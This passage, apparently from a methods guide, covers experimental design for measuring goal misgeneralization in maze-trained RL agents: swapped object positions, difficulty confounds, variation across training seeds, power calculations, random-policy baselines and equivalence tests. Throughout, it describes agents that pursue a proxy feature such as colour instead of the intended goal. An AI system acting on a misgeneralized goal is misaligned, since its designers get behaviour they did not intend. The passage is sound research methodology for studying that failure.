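| Always wants the gem | 100% | 0% of levels |

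*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models chose between two options that traded one value against another. The experimenters swapped the labels A and B, and one model, Opus, answered B 20 times out of 20 in both orders. Its average was exactly 0.50, the same as a perfectly balanced model's, even though its answers did not depend on the content of the options. Counting how often the letter stayed the same after the swap revealed the bias. In a maze, the share of levels in which the agent goes to the same square both times can reveal the same kind of bias.

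Swapping the objects on two squares does not make a level useful if one square blocks the way to the other. The agent reaches whichever object is on the nearer square in both versions, which pulls the average towards 50% regardless of its goal.

### When an edit has to change difficulty

Some features can't be separated from difficulty. If an experimenter replaces one piece of cheese with three, the nearest piece is usually closer. If each piece is placed at random and is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 20 steps away, the average distance is 10.5 steps to a single piece and about 5.5 to the nearest of three. An agent that doesn't care about the number of pieces would still get cheese sooner with three pieces.

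The experimenter can solve most of this problem by leaving the single piece where it was and adding two more farther away, so the nearest piece is at the same distance in both levels. The extra pieces still make accidental contact more likely, and the experimenter can measure this effect in a run where those two pieces are invisible.

If no placement works, the experimenter can measure the effect of difficulty separately. Suppose moving the cheese out of the corner lengthens the path from 10 steps to 20, and the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 60%. In a second comparison, the cheese stays in the corner and the mouse starts 20 steps away instead of 10. If success falls only to 90%, the longer path explains about 5 of the 35 points, and the cheese's position or some other consequence of moving it explains the remaining 30. This assumes that a longer path lowers success by the same amount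 for both cheese positions. Testing a few path lengths with the cheese in each position shows whether that is plausible.

Another way to rule out difficulty as the cause of a lower score is to choose an edit that makes the level easier, as in the simplified Atari games of Delfosse and colleagues.

When the feature varies in training, the rewards may need adjusting too. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026) describes a robot that places different numbers of cubes. More cubes take more steps, so with a fixed discount factor the bonus for finishing would shrink as the number grew. At 0.99, for example, the bonus would keep 37% of its value over 100 steps but only 5% over 300. The method therefore sets the factor for an episode of $D$ steps to

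$$\gamma=1-\frac{3}{D},$$

which leaves the bonus at about $e^{-3}$, or 5% of its value, whatever the number of cubes. Each cube also earns a bonus the first time the robot places it, and dividing that bonus by the number of cubes keeps the total the same. These adjustments stop the number of cubes from changing the balance between the rewards. They don't make ten cubes as easy to place as two, so agents trained on different numbers still need a test of skill.

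If none of these methods separates the feature from difficulty, the result measures their joint effect. Researchers can then report that success fell when they moved the cheese and lengthened the path, but they can't conclude that the agent does not want the cheese.

### Checklist

**Before running the agent**

1. Draw every level at the agent's resolution and count the pixels that each object changes in each colour channel. Drop levels where an object is invisible, or redraw the object.
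2. Check that the tested feature did not tell the agent anything about the layout in training.
3. Use a solver to confirm that the agent can reach both objects within the time limit, and that neither is on a shortest path to the other.
4. Match path lengths and best returns, then straight-line distances and numbers of turns.
5. Record the distances that still differ and the share of generated levels that passed all the checks.

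**While running it**

6. Run each object alone, and run the level with the objects invisible.
7. Measure incidental contact for each agent, with each object invisible in turn.
8. Run every level twice with the objects exchanged and everything else the same.
9. Record which object the agent reached first, which square it was on, how many steps it took, and whether time ran out.

**When reading the results**

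10. Report how often the agent went to the same square in both runs, next to the preference rate.
11. Give the observed rate with any corrected one. A corrected rate above 100% or below 0% means that an assumption has failed.
12. Use regression for small differences that remain, and check whether the answer changes when a distance enters or leaves the model.
13. If the edit had to change difficulty, compare it with an edit that changes difficulty by the same amount and leaves the tested feature alone.

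## Training seeds, baselines and statistical power

A preference rate describes only the agents tested, even when the levels are matched. Langosco and colleagues gave an agent trained on a yellow line the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. Another training seed produces a different network, whose choices can't be inferred from those episodes.

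### Episodes, levels and training runs

The usual 95% confidence interval for 91 successes in 102 episodes runs from about 82% to 94%. It accounts for chance in which episodes came up, so if the same agent played thousands more mazes of the same kind, its success rate would probably fall in that range. But it doesn't account for anything that was the same in every episode, such as the training run that produced the agent, the poor visibility of the red line, and the one-sided rule for excluding mazes. Running ten thousand episodes would narrow the interval to less than a percentage point either way without addressing any of these.

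*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single laboratory rat, and a training algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies. Agents trained with the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and then gather different experience, so studying one agent is not enough to describe the algorithm.

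Showing that a particular agent prefers the gem requires many episodes on many levels, and showing that its training method produces such agents also requires many training runs.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the three sources of variation separately. The agents had to pick up a red ball in small XLand-MiniGrid levels. There were two kinds of network, one with memory and one without, and 30 training seeds for each. Every trained agent played the same 64 test levels three times with fresh random actions. The model for the result of agent $s$ on level $l$ in repeat $r$ is

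$$y_{slr}=\mu+a_s+b_l+(ab)_{sl}+e_{slr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is how much better or worse the agent is than average, and $b_l$ is how easy the level is. The term $(ab)_{sl}$ is how well that level happens to suit that agent, and $e_{slr}$ is chance within one episode. With $n_s$ agents, $n_l$ levels and $n_r$ repeats, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma_l^2}{n_l}+\frac{\sigma_{sl}^2}{n_s n_l}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_s n_l n_r}.$$

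For the network without memory, the four variances were 0.0032 for agents, 0.0911 for levels, 0.0184 for the combination and 0.1313 for chance. Training more agents doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the levels. With 64 levels, this alone adds an uncertainty of about 7 points either way to any claim about new levels. Getting it below 5 points would take at least 140 levels.

If two conditions use the same levels, the level term cancels from the comparison, but the conclusion covers only those levels. A different set of levels can change the result. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared the same agents, which used two types of network, on three draws of test levels from the Procgen game Heist. The p-value for the difference in their scores on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

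### The same training, a hundred times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek could study training seeds properly because their repaired 5 by 5 maze made agents cheap to train. In each experiment, they trained 100 agents in exactly the same way except for the training seed, then tested all of them on the same 1,000 levels. The first 100 learned to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds:

| Choice in the test | What the 100 agents did |
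|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference |
| Yellow gem or green line | Many preferred the line, while others preferred the gem |
| Yellow gem or blue line | Some lost their skill |

In the first two tests, most agents could still navigate efficiently. An experimenter who trained only one agent and tested it with the green line could have reported a preference for either colour or shape, depending on the training seed.

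Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to whether an agent happens to find the yellow line through the red channel or the green one, since the reward doesn't favour either. The consequences are easiest to see on a black background:

| Channel the agent relies on | Yellow gem | Green line | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible, unfamiliar shape | Invisible | Gem |
| Green | Visible, unfamiliar shape | Visible, familiar shape | Line |

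The agents in the first and second rows could be following the same rule in different channels, even though the first seems to respond to colour and the second to shape. An agent that used the green channel and ignored shape should not prefer the line, so shape probably matters too.

To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a green line and a red line of the same shape. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the channel matters, agents that prefer green to red should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because the red line is missing from the green channel. They tended to do so, and a straight-line fit from the first preference to the second accounted for 56% of the variance between agents ($R^2 = 0.56$).

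That is good evidence for the channel explanation, but it leaves 44% unexplained. With 1,000 episodes per agent, chance typically moves a preference rate by less than two points, so it can't account for much of the rest. Some of the remainder may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Some agents also don't fit the channel explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape and just had an added preference for green.

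Another 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, so the agents had no choice of channel to make, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. The researchers say they don't know why.

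They also can't say which source of randomness was responsible, because their training seed changed both the initial weights and the training levels. A factorial design that crosses ten sets of initial weights with ten sets of training levels would separate the two. It takes 100 agents, or about 67 GPU hours in this maze. If agents with the same initial weights make similar choices regardless of which levels they trained on, the weights are the cause.

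### One agent in five hundred

Some behaviour is so rare that even 100 agents may not show it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, then tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had single-channel colours, and it had a strong preference for purple lines.

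If one agent in 500 behaves in some unusual way, the chance of meeting at least one among $n$ agents is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n.$$

This is 2% for ten agents, 18% for 100 and 64% for 512. Reaching 95% takes 1,497 agents, or about 1,000 GPU hours at 40 minutes each. Training the same number of agents in the original Procgen maze, at 40 GPU hours each, would take about 60,000 GPU hours.

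The figure of one in 500 is rough, because one case among 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found these agents by searching thousands of measurements for anything odd, which exaggerates how common each oddity is. Testing Agent-439 on new levels would show whether its preference is real, but estimating how often such agents appear would require new training runs.

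The same arithmetic applies when every agent behaves alike. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across multiple training seeds. Even if all of ten agents showed it, the 95% interval would run from 72% to 100%, so more than a quarter of all training runs could still turn out differently. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this kind of interval for 50 training seeds, which makes it much narrower. When none of the 50 agents shows a behaviour, the interval still allows for up to 7.1% of new agents to show it.

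### How many agents a 10-point difference takes

Before training anything, an experimenter can estimate how many agents the study needs. Say the question is whether adding texture to the walls during training changes how often agents choose the gem, and a difference of 10 percentage points would matter. A study has 80% power if it would detect a true difference of that size four times in five. With separate agents in the two groups, each group needs

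$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.8})^2\left(\sigma^2+\dfrac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

agents, where $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true preference rate between training runs, $p$ is the typical rate and $m$ is the number of episodes per agent. The two $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and to 80% power. Their sum squared is 7.85.

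With $\sigma=0.2$, $p=0.5$ and 100 episodes, this gives $2\times7.85\times0.0425/0.01=66.7$, which rounds up to 67 agents per group. With 1,000 episodes, it gives 64. Running ten times as many episodes reduces the group size by only three agents because almost all the variance comes from differences between agents.

The formula assumes that

- the training runs are independent and the two groups have the same spread,
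- each agent's episodes are independent, given that agent's preference rate,
- the group averages are roughly normally distributed.

If the question is about a test condition, such as whether the same agents prefer the gem more on a black background than on a grey one, each agent can play both. Its general leaning towards gems then cancels. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true difference from one agent to the next. The number of agents is

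$$n=\frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.8})^2\left(\tau^2+\dfrac{2p(1-p)}{m}\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$ and 100 episodes per condition, 12 agents are enough. A t-test, which is the right choice for so few agents, needs about 14. In the 5 by 5 maze, 12 agents take 8 GPU hours, while two groups of 67 agents take about 89 GPU hours.

Two training methods can't share an agent, but they can share training seeds, though this may not make the comparison more precise. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, final success varied between training seeds by 8.7 points for one kind of network and 8.2 for the other. If sharing a seed made no difference, the gap between the two networks would vary by $\sqrt{8.7^2+8.2^2}\approx12$ points, and the published interval implies almost exactly that. Seeds that gave better results for one network apparently didn't tend to do so for the other.

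#### Where the standard deviation comes from

The number of training seeds needed depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation between runs, which differs greatly between studies. Guides to training language models often work with small values. One of them, *What Broke & Why* (2026), measured $\sigma=0.05$, at which detecting a 10-point gain takes four seeds per group, a 5-point gain takes 16, and a 2-point gain takes 99. But that is the spread of a score that training pushes up in every run. Training doesn't push agents towards either gems or lines, so their choices can vary more between runs. If half the agents choose the gem 80% of the time and the other half 20%, then $\sigma=0.3$, and detecting a 10-point difference takes 144 seeds per group.

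*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread. A pilot that small is useful but gives only a rough estimate. If it shows a standard deviation of 0.2, the true value could plausibly be between 0.14 and 0.37, and the required group size could be anywhere from 34 to more than 200. It is safer to plan for the upper part of that range, or to use the pilot only to decide whether the study is feasible.

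Keeping each agent's measured rate, rather than converting it to a yes-or-no label, also helps. Reveron-Fonseca found that about 11 paired seeds could detect a 10-point gap in success, but 93 were needed to detect a 10-point gap in the share of agents that had "acquired" the task. Replaying the saved agents changed that label for 8 of 30. Labelling every agent with a measured rate above 80% a "gem seeker" would lose information in the same way, since an agent whose true rate is 80% would get the label about half the time.

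Training many agents does not fix a confounded comparison. In the same study, the network with memory beat the one without by 25 points and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds, but the agents were using their memory mostly to track how many steps had passed. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the step count to a memory-free network of the same size, that network came within 3.3 points of the one with memory on new levels.

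### What a random policy scores on the same levels

An agent with no skill still runs into objects by chance. Keshari therefore argues that every score should be compared with the score of a policy that picks its moves at random, run on the same levels with the same test code. Measuring this baseline takes minutes.

The study trained six agents on each of eight Procgen games and tested them on new levels. Each agent played once by sampling from its action probabilities and once by always taking its most probable action. These are the average returns for four of the games:

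| Game | Random policy | Sampled actions | Most probable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, random movement reached it in about a third of the levels. This figure comes from the easier version of the game, with the coin in its usual place, so it can't be applied to the moved-coin test. But it shows that reaching the coin can be weak evidence of a goal.

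In Heist, the agents did no better than random movement on new levels. With more training, their return on the levels they had trained on rose to 6.94, against a random-movement floor of 3.54, while their return on new levels stayed at the floor. If such agents chose between two objects in new levels, we could not infer from their choices what they had learned to pursue, even though their training curves showed improvement. Langosco and colleagues trained for 25 times as many steps as Keshari's shorter runs and on 500 times as many levels, so their Heist-based agents may well have been above the floor, though this is worth checking.

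The baseline in a preference test is the rate at which a random policy reaches a given object first, which need not be 50%. A random policy tends to reach the nearer object first, so if the gem is nearer in most levels, the policy will reach the gem first more often. Including a copy of each level with the two objects swapped removes this imbalance, and running a random policy on the final set of levels confirms that it is gone.

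### Sampled or most probable actions

With the same networks and levels, the Miner agents did five times as well as random movement when they sampled their actions, but worse than random movement when they always took the most probable action. An experimenter who used the second rule for choosing actions would have concluded that the agents had lost their skill.

Keshari's likely explanation is that these agents were often unsure. When several actions have nearly equal probabilities, an agent that always takes the most probable one can repeat a mistake that a random move would have escaped. For example, if such an agent has no memory and nothing else in the maze moves, it receives the same picture each time it returns to a square, so it makes the same move and goes round in circles until time runs out.

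Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. If an agent splits a 60% probability of going left evenly across three equivalent actions, each gets 20%, and an action for going up with 25% becomes the most probable choice. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. Returns in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor, so the splitting is probably not the main cause.

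In a test of goals, the rule for choosing actions can also change the size of the measured preference. An agent might always come to the same kind of fork, with the gem on one side and the line on the other, and assign probability 0.55 to turning towards the gem. Sampling actions and always taking the most probable one are different policies, so the preference rate is correctly 55% for the first and 100% for the second.

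PPO trains a policy that samples its actions, so the main result should normally come from testing with sampled actions. A DQN's trained policy always takes the highest-valued action. Experimenters need to check in the code how the test selects actions. Keshari examined twelve Procgen codebases, eleven of which tested agents on new levels. He found that all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, the family that includes PPO, but in nine of them the code that ran the test did not explicitly choose sampling.

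### Counting agents, not episodes

Twenty agents with 1,000 episodes each give 20,000 results. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points for a preference near 50%. If the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correct standard error for the training method is about $0.2/\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5 percentage points, which is about 13 times as large.

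The simplest remedy is to compute one number per agent and analyse those 20 numbers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, takes this approach and points out that 200 test questions do not amount to 200 training seeds. It uses a permutation test, which assumes that if a change of condition has no effect, the agents' differences are symmetric around zero, so each is as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs in every possible way and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the observed one. Five agents allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and at least six agents are needed to get below 0.05.

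A mixed model uses the individual episodes and still respects the differences between agents. For the probability $p_{sl}$ that agent $s$ picks the gem on level $l$, one can write

$$\ln\frac{p_{sl}}{1-p_{sl}}=\mu+\beta x+a_s+c_s x+b_l.$$

Here $x$ is 0 in one condition and 1 in the other, and $\beta$ is the average effect of the condition. The agent's general leaning is $a_s$, its departure from the average effect is $c_s$, and the influence of the level is $b_l$. The model treats all three as random draws. People often omit the term $c_s x$. Without it, the model assumes that the condition affects every agent equally, so 1,000 more episodes from one agent seem as informative as 1,000 episodes from new agents.

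Mixed models are most useful when there are few levels, or when some agents have fewer usable episodes than others. They usually assume that the agents' tendencies are normally distributed, which is wrong if the agents form two distinct groups. Researchers should therefore plot one dot per agent before fitting the model, as in the plots that Ramanauskas and Şimşek published.

### Averages that hide a split

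General advice on reinforcement learning statistics comes mostly from work that compares algorithms' scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that the median score required closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. Most published comparisons on those games used three or five.

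Few laboratories can afford that, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend getting more information from a handful of runs. Resampling the runs many times (a bootstrap) gives a confidence interval, though with only three runs the interval is too narrow. They also recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme results have little influence.

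That second recommendation can do harm in a test of goals. If 80 agents choose the gem 90% of the time and 20 choose it 10% of the time, the mean is 74%, but the interquartile mean is 90% because it leaves out the 20 agents that learned something else. Showing the whole distribution of scores, which Agarwal and colleagues also suggest, suits this purpose much better.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a confidence interval for an average shrinks as the number of runs grows, so a narrow one doesn't mean that the agents are alike. They trained 100 agents per task with each of two algorithms on 59 control tasks, and only about a third of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve. In one task, 30% of the PPO agents failed, and they fell outside the range of one standard deviation around the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood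 recommend reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would have revealed the 20 unusual agents above but would still miss an agent as rare as Agent-439.

### Many comparisons and claims of no effect

An agent with no preferences, tested on Brown and Young's 276 pairs of objects, would produce about 14 "significant" preferences at the 5% level. Holm's correction prevents most such false alarms. It sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/k$, the second with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two are significant. With 276 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0002 to be significant.

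The experimenter has to decide which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons before seeing the results. Keshari corrected across the eight games, separately for each action rule. Two games that had looked clearly above the floor by a simpler rule became inconclusive under the planned test and correction. The simplest way to lose less power is to test fewer things. If the candidate goals disagree on only three pairs, those three can form the main analysis and the other 273 can be exploratory.

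Agarwal and colleagues would replace significance tests with intervals because people misread the tests. They have a point, particularly about people taking "not significant" to mean "no effect". An agent that shows no significant preference for yellow may have played too few episodes for a preference to be detected.

To support the claim that colour doesn't matter, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first chooses a margin, such as 5 points, below which a difference would be too small to care about. Two one-sided tests then check that the true difference is above −5 and below +5, which is equivalent to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. In Heist, the agents' return was 0.27 below the floor set by random movement, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to 0.31. The planned margin was about 0.32 either way. Keshari therefore could not conclude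 either that the agents differed from random movement or that they were equivalent to it.

Showing equivalence takes more agents than finding a large effect. Under the assumptions of the paired calculation, 80% power for an equivalence margin of 5 points takes about 52 agents instead of 12, if the true average difference is zero. Even a successful test concerns only the average. If half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, the average preference can be zero even though colour affects every agent's behaviour.

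### Why do studies disagree about colour and shape?

In the Procgen maze, colour seemed to beat shape. Brown and Young found the opposite on average, in mazes where agents chose between simple coloured symbols. The experiments differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| | Procgen maze, 2022 | 5 by 5 maze, 2023 | 8 by 8 maze, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | Several | 100 per experiment | One per training history |
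| Image the agent receives | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Width of one square | Under 3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | Cross, diamond, plus or ring in red, blue or black |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million per stage |
| Main result | Yellow gem beats red line | Depends on the line's colour and the training seed | Shape usually beats colour, but not for every object |

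Differences between training seeds could explain part of the disagreement. Brown and Young trained only 12 agents on a single goal, three for each shape. If preference rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, an average over three agents has a standard error of about 0.12. They also contrast the red-cross agent, which followed the shape, with the red-diamond agent, which followed the colour, but they trained only one of each. Brown and Young argue that the many related training histories partly make up for the missing seeds. That argument is reasonable for an average over features, but without repeated seeds they can't measure how much agents with the same history differ.

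Image size can explain only the original Procgen result, since the squares of the 5 by 5 maze are nearly as wide as Brown and Young's. Brown and Young connect their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping patches, tend to classify by shape. The Procgen agents used convolutional networks too, which weakens network type as an explanation. A different design or a shorter training run might still contribute.

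The remaining possible explanation is the difference in objects, and the colour channels may again help explain its effect. A yellow gem shares two channels with the yellow training line, while a red line shares only one, so the original test gave colour an advantage. An object's appearance in a channel also depends on the floor, so this advantage need not be larger in Brown and Young's mazes, even though red and blue objects share no channel. On a white floor, red and blue crosses both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, so an agent that relied on that channel would follow crosses of either colour. On a black floor, neither cross would appear in that channel. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the difference in results.

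A factorial experiment with Brown and Young's objects could cover every combination of a white or black floor, large or small squares, and a cross or diamond as the training shape. Using 20 training seeds in each of the eight cells would require 160 agents, which would take about 107 GPU hours to train at 40 minutes each. Each main effect would compare 80 agents with 80 others, enough to detect a 10-point difference under the assumptions above. An interaction, measured as half the difference between two effects, would have the same precision.

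Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports only narrow claims, such as that most agents trained on a yellow line in the 5 by 5 maze prefer a yellow gem to a red line, and that many of them prefer a green line to the yellow gem. "Agents prefer colour" and "agents prefer shape" are too general.
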